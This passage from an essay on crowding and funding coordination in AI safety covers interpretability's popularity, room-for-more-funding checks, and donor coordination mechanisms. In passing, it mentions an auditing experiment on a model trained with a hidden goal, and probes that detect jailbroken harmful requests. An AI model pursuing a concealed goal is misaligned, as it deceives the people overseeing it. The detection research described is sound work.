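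This could explain why there are more junior researchers than posts, but not why so many choose interpretability over control, which needs many of the same skills. One reason may be that fellows have to show results quickly. At the end of the winter 2023–24 programme, more than 60% of scholars saw their publication record as an obstacle to a career in AI safety. In the bacterium example from Bergstrom and colleagues, credit for partial results drew people to the first stage of a problem and left too few to finish it. A three-month fellowship creates a similar incentive, and interpretability offers many small projects that can lead to a paper.

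Investors have also funded interpretability for commercial reasons. The start-up Goodfire raised $50 million to find uses for interpretability before it had a product, which baffled Nanda. Some people suspect that interpretability is popular because it helps companies build more capable AI. A commenter on *a rocket interpretability analogy* thought this explained only a small part of its popularity and funding, and that companies often choose research based on what appeals to their research leaders and which good researchers are available. Either way, investors who hope to sell a product probably did not choose interpretability because philanthropists had neglected it.

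### The sparse autoencoder craze

The clearest case of researchers rushing in together within interpretability involved a single method, the sparse autoencoder. This is a second neural network that breaks a model's internal activity into a long list of possible concepts, only a few of which are active at any moment. Teams at MATS and Anthropic published papers on it at about the same time. Anthropic's team tried it on a very small language model and found, among other surprises, three separate concepts for one way of encoding data as text. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that the method then became "a bit of a craze in the field for most of 2024".

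Nanda's own team trained a large set of sparse autoencoders for other researchers to use. The work took about 20 million gigabytes of storage and about as much computing power as training GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI released in 2020.

His team then tested whether the method could recognize harmful requests, including ones where the user had tricked the model into answering. They compared it with linear probes, a much older and cheaper technique that applies ordinary statistics to the model's internal activity. The probes did much better, even on tricks absent from their training data. In March 2025, the team announced that it was giving the method lower priority. Nanda made the announcement slightly provocative to encourage others to move on, and by July he thought the field had largely corrected itself.

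This resembles an information cascade in some ways. A few impressive early results drew in many researchers, and contrary news from a respected team helped to end the rush. But people in a cascade learn nothing new once it starts, whereas these researchers were running experiments that exposed the method's weaknesses. Finding those weaknesses probably required some concentration of effort. Nanda complains that the field put too much into one technique, but he still thinks it was worth testing how far the ambitious approach could go.

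Sparse autoencoders became popular because they were widely discussed, so the label "neglected" can't explain the rush. If researchers were herding, they were following exciting results and one another.

### Useful results and an easier exit

Interpretability still produces useful work, which is the strongest reason to doubt that it has too many people. In one experiment that Nanda described, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked several teams to find it. Most succeeded, and a team that could use sparse autoencoders won so easily that its member in New York finished before colleagues on the Pacific coast had started work. In another, researchers extracted a strategic idea from AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, and taught it to grandmasters who had been unable to solve problems that relied on it. Nanda knows of no other case in which people have learned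 superhuman knowledge from an AI system this way.

Good results like these show that the average value of the work is high, but not how much one more researcher would add. Nanda's opinion is more relevant to that question. He no longer expects anyone to understand a model completely, but he sees plenty of useful, well-defined work left, such as finding out why a freely available model misbehaves. He is not sure that the expected value of entering the field is substantially lower than it was a few years ago. He thinks another good researcher would still be valuable in interpretability, but probably more valuable elsewhere unless she had a particular talent for it. This is mild crowding in the strict sense, and the evidence for it is one expert's judgement.

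Nanda also pointed out that a field can only grow as fast as it can hire and supervise people. Once the places for newcomers are full, extra applicants mostly lose time and have little effect on how much interpretability research gets done. They may not realize how poor their chances are, because even applicants who know the acceptance rate can overrate themselves, as Camerer and Lovallo's players did when they overlooked that their rivals were also good at trivia.

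People can probably leave interpretability more easily than the biomedical postdocs could leave their field after the NIH budget stopped growing. Someone who has spent a few months on interpretability has learned to run experiments on language models, which is useful in most technical AI safety work. Nanda suggests that people who are struggling to enter any area might benefit from learning some interpretability first. Cody Rushing, whom he supervised at MATS, now works full-time on AI control at Redwood Research. Senior researchers with a laboratory and a reputation in interpretability have more to lose by moving, so the surplus should shrink faster among beginners.

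## Checking room for more funding

Nanda could judge whether interpretability needed more people because he had worked in it for years. A donor who knows a niche less well can ask its organizations what they would do with more money and check the answers. GiveWell has worked on room for more funding since it started, and most of this method comes from its pages.

### What the next million would pay for

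Suppose an AI safety research group asks for $10 million on top of its current budget. A grantmaker finds out what each part of the money would pay for, estimates how much good that part would do, and compares the estimate with her funding bar.

| Part of the request | What it would pay for | Good done per dollar, relative to the bar |
|---|---|---|
| First $2 million | Computing power for current staff | 3 times |
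| Next $3 million | Five more researchers | 1.5 times |
| Last $5 million | A second team, which has no manager yet | 0.6 times |

The group has room for $5 million, because the next $5 million would fall below the bar. At that point the group is limited by its lack of a manager, and it may not be able to hire one quickly even with more money. The grantmaker then asks what other funders will give. If another foundation is about to give $2 million, the group will spend it on computing power. That leaves room for $3 million, and the grantmaker's first dollar will do 1.5 times as much good as the bar requires instead of three times as much.

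Since late 2009, GiveWell has asked promising charities how their activities would change at different levels of total funding. The answers also let it check later whether the charities did what they said. Money isn't always the main limit on a charity's work. GiveWell argued that Smile Train, which pays for surgery, was short of surgeons. Donors can't get round such limits by restricting a gift to one programme, because the charity can move its unrestricted money elsewhere.

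GiveWell's *Top Charities' Room for More Funding* (2019) applies the method to several charities. A charity's funding gap is the amount it said it could use well over three years, minus what it already had or would probably receive. GiveWell compared the value of filling each gap with that of giving cash to very poor households.

| Charity and use of the money | Gap | Value, as a multiple of cash | Priority |
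|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria Consortium, preventive drugs in four countries | $36M | 17 | High |
| Against Malaria Foundation, nets in its current countries | $36M | 17 | High |
| Against Malaria Foundation, countries not yet identified | Tens of millions | 17 | Lower |
| Deworm the World, treatment in India | $1.7M | 100 | Lower |
| GiveDirectly, cash transfers | Over $450M | 1 | Lower |

GiveWell (2015) had begun to rank funding gaps as well as charities, because a charity's first million dollars can do much more than its twentieth. It also graded gaps by how likely a charity was to slow down without the money. Deworming in India had by far the highest value per dollar, but the charity running it already had enough in reserve to pay for it, so a donation was unlikely to change its plans in the next year.

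Max Dalton and Cotton-Barratt, cited by Pablo in *Room for more funding*, argue that returns usually fall smoothly as funding grows. Describing the whole curve is therefore clearer than naming a "gap", which can suggest that money is valuable up to some total and useless afterwards. Returns can also rise in places. Basnak, a grantmaker who sometimes checks room for more funding hire by hire, notes that when an organization grows from two people to four, a new hire may do something it couldn't do before, such as advising very wealthy donors. Funding that hire can be worth more than the organization's earlier spending.

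### The Against Malaria Foundation

In late 2011, GiveWell made the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), which buys insecticide-treated bednets, its top-ranked charity. Over the next two years, the recommendation brought AMF $10.6 million. AMF spent about $1 million on one distribution in Malawi but couldn't finalize a deal large enough to use most of the rest. In November 2013, GiveWell announced in *Change in Against Malaria Foundation recommendation status (room-for-more-funding-related)* that it would stop recommending donations to AMF until AMF had committed most of the money.

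Charities had carried out AMF's earlier distributions, which were fairly small, the largest involving 270,000 nets. By 2013 AMF could afford about four million, so it had to negotiate with governments, which could often get nets from much bigger funders that could supply a whole country. GiveWell thought that AMF's size and its demands for data were probably the main obstacles, but it couldn't separate them from other causes, such as AMF's reluctance to pay for shipping and monitoring. AMF thought the most important cause was its insistence on safeguards against theft.

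AMF lacked room for more funding, although its niche still had room because nets were in short supply worldwide. GiveWell expected that a few million dollars more would only increase the number of distributions AMF had to find. But $30–40 million might have helped, because AMF could then have supplied an entire country by itself. Similarly, niche B in the earlier example yielded nothing until it had $15 million.

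AMF disagreed that it lacked room for more funding, and Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give more to effective charities, kept recommending it. Giving What We Can's *Thought the question of the most effective charity was settled?* (2013) reported that AMF was discussing distributions worth $40 million. Its *Our recommended charities for the year* (2014) reported that AMF began 2014 with about $12.5 million and had committed $10.3 million of it by early December. GiveWell then recommended AMF again. The main drawback was a delay of up to three years, and GiveWell still thought the original recommendation had been worth the risk. More recently, Coefficient Giving described a single grant of $22 million to AMF, about twice what AMF had struggled to spend.

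A commenter on GiveWell's announcement suggested that AMF's difficulties might be a good sign. If governments accepted its nets only when they had no alternative, those nets were less likely to replace ones that another funder would have provided. GiveWell later found evidence that partly contradicted this. Other funders had picked up some of the distributions that AMF considered but didn't fund, and GiveWell began to adjust its estimates to account for this.

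Many donors followed GiveWell's published ranking, and money reached the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) faster than the charity could use it. GiveWell tracked the money, changed the ranking, and began to set limits. For December 2014 to March 2015, it capped donations to AMF from individual donors at $5 million, and they gave $4.5 million. It advised them to split each $7.50 among four charities, with $5 going to AMF. Someone who publishes a list of neglected AI niches could likewise state how much funding each can use before readers should move on to the next.

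### Five groups and $50 million

In May 2026 Luke Muehlhauser, who leads one of Coefficient Giving's AI teams, asked people on the Effective Altruism Forum to apply for grantmaking jobs. He expected each new grantmaker to direct over $30 million in the first year. With one fewer grantmaker, he wrote, that money would usually sit in an account for another year.

The blogger Scott Alexander, who sometimes evaluates grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, was confused by this. He named five groups that he thought could each absorb another $10 million: Palisade, Apollo and METR, which test AI systems for dangerous abilities or behaviour; MATS; and Tarbell, which supports journalists who cover AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund moves millions of dollars to such groups after temporary evaluators study the question for a month or two. He asked why Coefficient Giving can't do the same, if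 that works.

Alexander called his list a quick proof of concept and claimed only that the extra money would do more good than harm. A funding bar is a much higher standard, so his claim could be true of all $50 million even if Coefficient Giving was right to withhold the money.

Muehlhauser gave reasons why a group that Coefficient Giving thinks well of may still have a funding gap, though he didn't discuss the five groups individually. An outside donor should respond differently to each reason.

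- *The group wants other funders.* It may be trying to depend less on Coefficient Giving. An outside donor can then provide something that Coefficient Giving can't, which makes this the best reason to give.

- *The extra spending falls below the bar.* A donor who trusts Coefficient Giving's judgement should look for something better, unless her own next-best option is worse still.

- *The room appeared recently.* Coefficient Giving may have made a grant not long ago and can't check every grantee again every few months. The gap is real but may not last. If Coefficient Giving would have filled it six months later, an outside gift buys six months of extra work and then frees Coefficient Giving's money for another grant.

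- *The review is in a queue.* An outside gift again mainly buys time, and is worth most if the group would otherwise lose staff or miss a deadline. But the money it frees may sit unused for a while, because Coefficient Giving is short of people to review the next grant too.

- *News of a grant hasn't spread.* Coefficient Giving may already have approved a large grant, so there is no gap, and the donor should ask the group before giving.

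Outsiders usually can't tell which explanation applies. Another commenter pointed out that Coefficient Giving had funded almost all of Alexander's five groups, most of them within the past year. But past grants don't show whether a group could spend another $10 million well.

As for temporary evaluators, Muehlhauser said most of his new staff's time would go into working out what the field lacked and persuading someone to start it. This takes far longer than choosing among applications. His colleague Julian Hazell has estimated that only 30 to 60 people in the world seriously evaluate AI safety grants. Hazell also reported that Coefficient Giving's technical safety grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to over $140 million in 2025 as the team tripled in size, while the good done per dollar stayed about the same. If so, the team hadn't run out of good projects at $40 million. But Hazell was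 judging his own employer's grants, and a funder recruiting grantmakers has some reason to stress the need for them.

GiveWell's experience also suggests that the amount of room a funder finds depends on how hard it looks. GiveWell (2021) expected its room for more funding to grow from about $200 million in 2020 to $450 million in 2021, mainly because it had a larger research team and had decided to look for opportunities about as good as its existing ones, not only better ones. So when money for a niche goes unspent, the niche may be full, or it may just be that nobody has had time to search it for opportunities.

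### Are outside donors' options two to five times better?

In October 2025 Coefficient Giving told prospective donors that it could typically recommend AI safety grants 2–5 times as cost-effective as the marginal grants of Good Ventures, its main funding partner. *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (Coefficient Giving, 2025) gives four reasons, two of which support the claim fairly well.

Good Ventures chooses not to fund some work that Coefficient Giving considers outstanding, and it may not be a suitable funder for some conservative groups that could help with AI policy. Other groups need a particular kind of donor. For example, a group working on European policy benefits from European funders. Many of Coefficient Giving's top grantees also want less than half their money to come from any one source, so each dollar from another donor can allow them to accept about one more from Good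 Ventures.

That second dollar isn't free, because Good Ventures would have spent it on something else. If a dollar does v units of good at the grantee and b units in Good Ventures' marginal grant, the outside donor's dollar adds

v + (v − b) = 2v − b.

An outside dollar does three times as much good as a marginal dollar from Good Ventures when the grantee is twice as good as the marginal grant, but the match adds nothing when the grantee is only as good as the marginal grant.

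The other two reasons support the claim less well. Coefficient Giving says that new funders can correct its blind spots, and admits that it was slow to act on the view that AI progress was raising the value of technical safety work. This is a good argument for independent donors, but Coefficient Giving can't recommend a grant whose value it has overlooked. It also says that AI safety as a whole is underfunded, since climate philanthropy is about 20 times as large. If so, Good Ventures' marginal grants are good too, and underfunding doesn't explain why an outside donor's would be better.

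Coefficient Giving has a stake in the claim, because it offers to advise anyone who gives at least $250,000 a year to AI safety. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) says that its change of name reflects a growing focus on working with many donors. Coefficient Giving gave no calculations for the 2–5 range. Benjamin Todd, a founder of 80,000 Hours who helped to allocate a Survival and Flourishing Fund round, provides some outside support. He estimated in January 2025 that groups in areas Good Ventures had stopped funding faced a bar 1.5 to 3 times as high.

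The advantage may have shrunk since then. According to Manifund's figures, funders other than Coefficient Giving expect to give more than five times as much in 2026 as in 2025, while Coefficient Giving's total rises by a factor of about 2.4. If the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to total funding for both groups, the range of 2–5 becomes about 0.9–2.2. This probably overstates the change, because much of the new money will go to work that Good Ventures also funds. Still, the October 2025 ratio is a poor guide for a donor in 2026, particularly as Coefficient Giving published it to attract more donors.

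### When a funder lowers its bar

Two large funders lowered their bars for global health in 2026. GiveWell's fell from 8 times its benchmark to 6 times (*Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment*, 2026). Coefficient Giving halved its bar in July, so each dollar it spends must now do as much good as giving $1,000, rather than $2,000, to someone who earns $50,000 a year.

Both funders lowered their bars because they expected more money, so these changes do not show that good opportunities are running out. GiveWell sets its bar where it expects to fund everything it finds above it. If the grantmaker in the first example halved her bar, the research group's second team would pass, and the group's room for more funding would double from $5 million to $10 million although nothing about the group had changed.

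A funder's bar for grants can also rise when its funding stays the same. Open Philanthropy once explained that its bar for a given amount of money had risen because new programmes had helped it find better opportunities.

Saturation depends on how a niche's grants compare with the funder's alternatives. When bars fall everywhere, those alternatives get worse too, so a lower bar shows only that the funder will now make some grants it would previously have rejected. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) estimates that the funder's new bar is about 4.5 times GiveWell's benchmark, compared with 6 times for GiveWell's own bar. Coefficient Giving increased its grant to GiveWell mainly to bring the two bars closer together.

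If a funder kept making grants in a niche even though they did less good per dollar than grants it was rejecting elsewhere, that would be better evidence of saturation. Muehlhauser mentioned a bar for AI grants in his reply to Alexander but didn't say how high it was, so donors can't make this comparison for AI risk niches.

### Where the answers mislead

Organizations have good reason to overstate their room for more funding. Charity staff almost never tell GiveWell that they have enough money. In its first year, GiveWell asked applicants what they would do with a large increase in funding. According to its *Some simple ways to check “room for more funding”*, charities tended to say what they thought funders wanted to hear, and often guessed badly. Financial accounts are harder to tailor to funders, and very large reserves may mean that a charity can't spend its money productively. In AI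 safety, an ambitious budget may partly reflect Coefficient Giving's encouragement to ask for more.

Estimates of room for more funding go out of date. In November 2021 GiveWell expected to raise more than it could spend well, but by July 2022 it expected a shortage of money (GiveWell 2022). In 2021 it also predicted that in 2025 it would have about $960 million available and find $1.5 billion of good opportunities, though it warned that it wasn't very confident. It committed $418 million in 2025.

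Adding up each organization's room for more funding can overstate how much a niche can use. Suppose five groups could each use $10 million to hire ten researchers, but only 20 qualified researchers are available. Each group's estimate may be honest, but together they can use only about $20 million. The other $30 million would mostly raise salaries or move people between groups. So even if Alexander was right about each of his five groups, they might not have been able to use all $50 million at once.

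Donors also have to subtract from a funding gap the money that will arrive anyway, which is hard when each donor's decision depends on the others'. If two foundations each expect the other to fill a gap, both may leave it open. In its 2019 figures, GiveWell subtracted the money that charities would probably receive regardless of its advice on where the next donation would do most good. This makes sense for an adviser with many followers, but a single donor following that advice also needs to know how many of the others will give.

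A proper check takes both the funder and the charity a lot of time, so GiveWell does it only for charities it considers highly promising. A small donor might reasonably rely on someone else's check if it is recent and includes a figure for how much more money the organization can use.

### Spending before the wave

Coefficient Giving committed $175 million to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026 and raised this to $1 billion seven months later, mostly because it expected Good Ventures and other donors to have more to give in future. Spending early lets a funder save lives relatively cheaply, before new donors take the best opportunities. But Coefficient Giving warned that the expected money depends on extremely volatile assets and may well never arrive.

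Suppose many small AI safety funders have a total of $200 million to spend over two years, and other donors will give $100 million in each year. The good done each year is S · ln(x), where x is the total spent that year by all donors. If no new donors are coming, the funders should spend $100 million a year. If new donors are certain to bring $200 million in the second year, the funders should spend all their money in the first, so that each year has $300 million. This does about 0.12 S more good than an even split.

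If the funders spend everything early and the new donors never come, the second year has only $100 million, and the funders lose about 0.29 S compared with an even split. Spending everything early therefore beats an even split only if the chance that the new donors come is above about 71%. If that chance is 50%, the best plan is to spend about $131 million in the first year.

The funders can also overshoot when the wave does arrive. Suppose new donors are certain to bring $100 million in the second year. With an even split of existing funds, the first year would have $200 million and the second $300 million, so each small funder would do more good by moving its spending to the first year. If they all do so, the first year has $300 million and the second $200 million. The total good done is the same as before, because the shortage has only moved from one year to the other. Moving half as much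 would have given both years $250 million.

The best argument for spending early, which the example leaves out, is that early grants can make later money more useful. In *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026), Coefficient Giving predicts that a big question will be whether there are enough fundable plans and enough leaders to carry them out. A grant that trains a manager or a grantmaker in 2026 could raise the value of money that arrives in 2028. The second year might also matter less than the first if very capable AI is close.

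AI safety lost a funder in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and the FTX Future Fund, which the exchange's founders financed, shut down. The fund had promised large sums earlier that year. A member of the Effective Altruism Forum recalled that many people had left their jobs to start AI safety organizations. Funding then fell to about its earlier level, but more people were competing for it, much as biomedical researchers were after the NIH budget stopped growing.

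Donors who read the same news can also all leave a good opportunity at once. Coefficient Giving expected its $1 billion grant to discourage some people from giving to GiveWell, since the next dollar there would now do less good. It thought this reaction was partly rational, but that donors would be wrong to give the drop too much weight. If enough of them left after the same announcement, GiveWell would have less money than it had planned for and might have to raise its bar again. Some of those donors would then have moved to causes where their money did less good.

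## Coordination among funders and researchers

Too many donors can leave a cause after the same announcement partly because none of them knows what the others will do. They could tell one another, but they sometimes have a good reason to keep their plans private. Karnofsky explained why at the end of 2014, in GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”*. If two donors both like a charity and either could fill its funding gap, each would rather the other did.

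### Two donors and one favourite

Suppose Alice and Bob each have $1 million to give. They agree that charity C is the best available, and both value funding it at 10. C needs exactly $1 million, and any more would achieve nothing. They have different second choices, and each values funding their own at 6 and the other's at 2. Each cell gives the value of the outcome to Alice, then to Bob.

| | Bob gives to C | Bob gives to his second choice |
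|---|---|---|
| Alice gives to C | 10, 10 | 12, 16 |
| Alice gives to her second choice | 16, 12 | 8, 8 |

Alice does better by giving to her second choice if Bob is going to fund C, their shared favourite, and by funding C herself if he isn't. Bob is in the same position, so the game has two pure-strategy equilibria. In each, one donor funds C and the other gets more of what he or she wants, so each donor hopes the other will commit first.

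If the two donors must choose without knowing each other's plans, the only symmetric equilibrium is for each to give to C with a probability of 40%. C then gets nothing 36% of the time and twice what it needs 16% of the time, and each donor has an expected payoff of 11.2. Karnofsky proposed that they be honest and split the gap. If each gives half to C and half to a second choice, and half the money does half the good, each gets 14.

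Two donors can also fail to fund the option they both prefer even when neither waits to give. EA Forum's *Philanthropic coordination* describes a case in which each immediately gives to a second choice, assuming the other will fund the favourite.

Alice and Bob conflict only because they disagree about which charity is second best. Michelle Hutchinson, commenting on Karnofsky's post, suggested that donors with similar values should pool their information and find the next-best charity together. Two donors who agreed on it would still need to talk, but neither would mind which of them funded C.

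### What honesty cost one donor

GiveWell faced this dilemma that same season. It thought SCI, a deworming charity, should raise no more than $6.3 million, but a donor who planned to give $1 million wanted SCI to raise up to $8.3 million. If GiveWell had counted this donor's money towards its limit, it would have directed $1 million less to SCI from other donors, and SCI would have ended up with about $6.3 million. If the donor had kept quiet, SCI would have received about $7.3 million. GiveWell set the target halfway, at $6.8 million, so that donors would still have some reason to share their plans.

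GiveWell also decided not to report too often on how much each charity had raised, because it feared that donors would each wait for the others to give. It planned to post a notice only when a charity seemed sure to reach its maximum. In the earlier two-niche example, showing funders the current totals nearly eliminated the loss from crowding, but those ten funders all wanted the same thing. When donors have different second choices, a running total also shows each of them when to hold back.

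GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015) compared three ways for one large donor to give alongside many small ones.

| Approach | What the large donor does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Funging | Waits, then fills whatever gap remains | Small gifts only replace its own money |
| Matching | Gives $1 for every $1 from others | Other people decide how much it gives, and where |
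| Splitting | Commits to a fixed share in advance | Part of the gap may stay open |

GiveWell chose splitting and recommended that Good Ventures fill all of the most urgent gaps and about half of the rest, which came to $44.4 million. Hoffman objected in *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding* that this treated other donors as opponents before any had started to hold back.

Reflective Disequilibrium's *Annual 'splitting' of funding gaps can be partial funging* (2016) pointed out that splitting can turn into funging over several years. Suppose a charity has a gap of $10 million and a large donor pays half of whatever gap it finds each year. If a small donor gives $1 million in the first year, the remaining gap is $4 million instead of $5 million, and the large donor's next grant falls from $2.5 million to $2 million, so half of the small donor's gift has replaced the large donor's money.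 Good Ventures dropped the approach in 2016 and now sets its giving to these charities from an overall budget.

### How the S-process divides money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses an algorithm called the S-process to deal with overlapping preferences. According to the fund's *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations*, Andrew Critch, Jaan Tallinn and Oliver Habryka developed it, and the S stands for "simulation".

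Evaluators estimate, for each application, how valuable the first dollar would be and how much funding it would take before another dollar was worth nothing. They can also adjust the shape of the curve in between. Suppose an evaluator rates project X at 10 for the first dollar, falling steadily to zero at $1 million, and project Y at 5, falling steadily to zero at $500,000. If she has $700,000 to allocate, she gives the first $500,000 to X. Another dollar to X is then worth 5, the same as the first dollar to Y, so she splits the remaining $200,000 equally. X gets $600,000 in total and Y gets $100,000.

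Now suppose another evaluator has already put $400,000 into X. The next dollar to X is then worth only 6 to the first evaluator, so she gives X another $400,000 and Y $300,000. She doesn't have to guess what her colleague will do, because the algorithm uses her lower values for further dollars as total funding rises.

Funders rate the evaluators in the same way. Each funder's next $1,000 goes to the evaluator whose choices that funder currently values most, and then to the application that evaluator currently values most. The evaluators write down their figures before reading and discussing one another's notes, and can revise the figures afterwards. Funders make the final decisions.

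This procedure makes the published results easy to misread. In 2025 the research group PIBBSS received about $1 million through one set of evaluators and $12,000 through another. The second set may have thought little of PIBBSS, or may have liked it but seen that it already had enough money.

### The 2026 round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund divides its evaluators into a Main Track of six people and two tracks of three, one for projects that promote freedom and one for those that promote fairness. The table compares the fund's estimates with what each track recommended, in millions of dollars. The 2025 results come from the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), and the 2026 results come from Manifund.

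| Evaluators | 2025 estimate | 2025 result | 2026 estimate | 2026 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | 6–12 | 15.0 | 10–20 | 13.5 |
| Freedom Track | 2–4 | 14.0 | 2–4 | 31.2 |
| Fairness Track | 2–4 | 1.8 | 2–4 | 8.0 |
| Average of all evaluators | none | 3.6 | none | 10.4 |
| Total | 10–20 | 34.3 | 14–28 | 63.1 |

In 2025, the Freedom Track had already recommended grants worth several times its estimate, yet the estimate for 2026 was the same. Moskovitz's contribution explains part of the 2026 excess, but Tallinn's share alone, $34.1 million, exceeded the top of the estimated range for the whole round.

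Every track can fund any eligible application, so the Freedom Track's $31 million is not a measure of spending on freedom. In 2025 its evaluators recommended $14 million, but across all tracks only $1.1 million went to applications about freedom alone. More than half of that year's money went to applications about neither freedom nor fairness. The track totals mainly show whose judgement the funders followed. In 2026 they gave out about half of the money on the recommendations of three people.

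Survival and Flourishing Corp runs the rounds. Its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, acknowledged in writing that the 2026 process had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators. The company also declined to facilitate some grants that evaluators had recommended.

Some of the confusion concerned a new panel of nine outside organizations. The company asked them for opinions on 30–35 proposed grants whose possible harms were disputed. Early messages described the panel as able to approve or veto grants, but Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) says the panel's opinions were never meant to be binding, and that Ashkie takes responsibility for the mistake.

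The poor forecast may matter more to other funders than these disputes do. Applications closed in April and the recommendations came out at the end of September, so anyone who relied on the forecast had the wrong figure for five months.

### Splitting the bill

Lightcone Commons opens a similar process to any funder who wants to join. When several want to support the same project, they split its cost in proportion to how much each is giving that round. If one funder is giving $9 million and another $1 million, and both like a $500,000 project, they pay $450,000 and $50,000. Hoffman had similarly said that Good Ventures' fair share should account for how much more it had to give than other donors.

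Habryka observes that investors want to be first into a good company, while donors want to be last into a good charity. Lightcone Commons tries to remove the advantage of donating last. Some people have budgets to make grants immediately, and the first money that the next round allocates to the same project goes to reimbursing them. Tallinn made his $10 million for the first round conditional on $10 million from others, so he couldn't end up funding everything alone.

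Before committing anything, funders on Lightcone Commons can read the applications and nearly all the evaluations, simulate where their money would go, and leave if they don't like the result. This should attract cautious donors, but a donor could also find out that others will pay for her favourite project and then spend her money elsewhere. She could also understate how much she likes the project. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, accepts that people can game the system a little, but thinks it would be obvious if they did. He is one of the evaluators, who receive 2% of the money that goes through them. The platform takes another 3%.

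### Pooled funds and joint calls

Funders can also agree on how much each will contribute before they see any applications. The Alignment Project, the UK AI Security Institute's £27 million programme, pools money from AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, and from other funders, including Schmidt Sciences and the Tactical Opportunities Fund. Four AI companies and several philanthropic funders set up a smaller pool, the AI Safety Fund, in late 2023. It had just over $10 million, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The fund lost its first manager, the Meridian Institute, when the institute announced in June 2025 that it was winding down.

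Once funders have pooled their money, they can't leave a particular project for another member to pay for, though they can still give less to the pool and rely on others to fill it. The Alignment Project doesn't publish how much each backer gave, so outsiders can't tell whether the money would have gone to alignment research anyway.

A joint call takes less organization and suits a single niche. Longview, Macroscopic and the Navigation Fund used one to start funding work on digital minds. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), in collaboration with Macroscopic, offered about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer. Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and others have also made a joint call for research on safety when many AI systems interact. If each funder had noticed the same gap and made its own call, applicants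 would have had to apply to each one, and the niche could have received several times what any one funder intended.

Seeing other people's commitments can also make donors give more. In October 2025, 35 wealthy families in a group called the Audacious Project met and committed $1.03 billion to more than a dozen nonprofits in two days. AP's *TED’s Audacious Project raised $1B from donors in 2 days* (2026) reports that many families give more than they have to, partly because the commitments others make in the room inspire them. Alice and Bob would do the opposite. Perhaps the families differ because these projects often need $40 million or more, so one family's gift makes the next more useful. The families had also chosen to join a group that gives together, so other donors might react differently.

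### Dividing the credit

Donors who act together may disagree about who achieved what. Suppose a project achieves 10 if a researcher and a funder both take part, and nothing otherwise. Each can claim all 10, because the project would have achieved nothing without them, so together they claim 20. If a second funder was ready to pay instead, neither funder made a difference, and neither should claim anything.

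The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, avoids both problems. Each participant's credit is the average of what they would add on arrival, taken over every possible order in which the participants could arrive. The credits always add up to the total. In 2019 Nuño Sempere proposed on the Effective Altruism Forum that people use Shapley values to measure their impact.

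| Funders ready to pay | Researcher's credit | Each funder's credit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 0.8 |

With two funders, for example, the researcher completes the project unless she is the first of the three to arrive, so she gets two thirds of the credit. As more funders become ready to pay, each one's credit falls quickly and the researcher's rises. A funder who counted credit this way would notice that a niche had plenty of money and few people, even if every project in it succeeded.

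The main objection to using Shapley values is that a fair share of the credit is a poor guide to what to do next. Suppose a project needs two donors to achieve 10 units of value, and Bob has already paid his half and can't get it back. Alice's half would add 10, but her Shapley value would be 5. If she could achieve 6 alone through another project, she would choose it to get more credit, and the two donors would achieve 6 in total instead of 10. She should treat Bob's payment as settled and choose the project where her own money adds the most.

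Shapley values are more useful before anyone has committed, when donors are deciding how to share a cost. Even then, calculating them requires estimating what every possible combination of donors would achieve, and ten donors have 1,024 combinations, including the empty one.

### Careers as a portfolio

80,000 Hours advises large groups to ask how their people should be spread across areas, which is sometimes called the portfolio approach. Each person then works where they have a comparative advantage, which may not be the area where they are most productive.

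Dana and Evan are choosing between interpretability and AI control. Dana would produce 9 in interpretability and 8 in control, while Evan would produce 6 and 2. If both choose the same area, their work overlaps, which halves Evan's contribution.

| Rule both follow | Dana | Evan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go where you are most productive | Interpretability | Interpretability | 12 |
| Go to the more neglected area (control) | Control | Control | 9 |
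| Go by comparative advantage | Control | Interpretability | 14 |

Dana is the better interpretability researcher, but she should leave interpretability to Evan because he would lose much more by moving. The neglectedness rule does worst here because it sends both of them to the same place regardless of what they are good at.

According to Effective Altruism Concepts' *philanthropic coordination*, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours proposes that donors give to any charity they think is among the best that the community should fund. A donor who follows this has no reason to wait for another donor to pay for a charity they both favour. But if the whole community agrees on a top charity, its members may all choose it, so they still need a way to decide who funds what.

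Researchers face the same coordination problem as funders. Suppose interpretability has 200 people and control has 50, and everyone reads that the best split is 150 and 100. If all 200 interpretability researchers switch, control ends up with 250 people. They would do better if each switched with a probability of one quarter, so that about 50 moved, and better still if the 50 with the greatest comparative advantage in control moved. But nobody knows who those 50 are, and a student may not know her own strengths until she has tried both areas. An organization such as MATS, which deliberately changed its mix of research areas, can coordinate such a shift more easily because it sees many applicants and controls a known number of places.

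### Wrong together

All these arrangements reduce accidental duplication, but they can also increase the damage from a shared mistake. Suppose five funders consider a good project, and each has a 40% chance of overlooking its merits. If they judge independently, the chance that all five overlook them is about 1%. If they rely on one joint evaluation that is no more accurate than their own, the chance is 40%.

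Evaluators may make similar mistakes even when they vote separately. There are only a few dozen of them, and some work for several funders. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) named six evaluators, three of whom returned in 2025. Of the fifteen evaluators Lightcone Commons had confirmed by November 2026, three had also worked publicly for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2024 or 2025. One of them, Mowshowitz, also publishes a long list of recommended charities. A donor who finds an organization on his list and then sees that two joint processes have funded it might count three endorsements, although all three could reflect his opinion.

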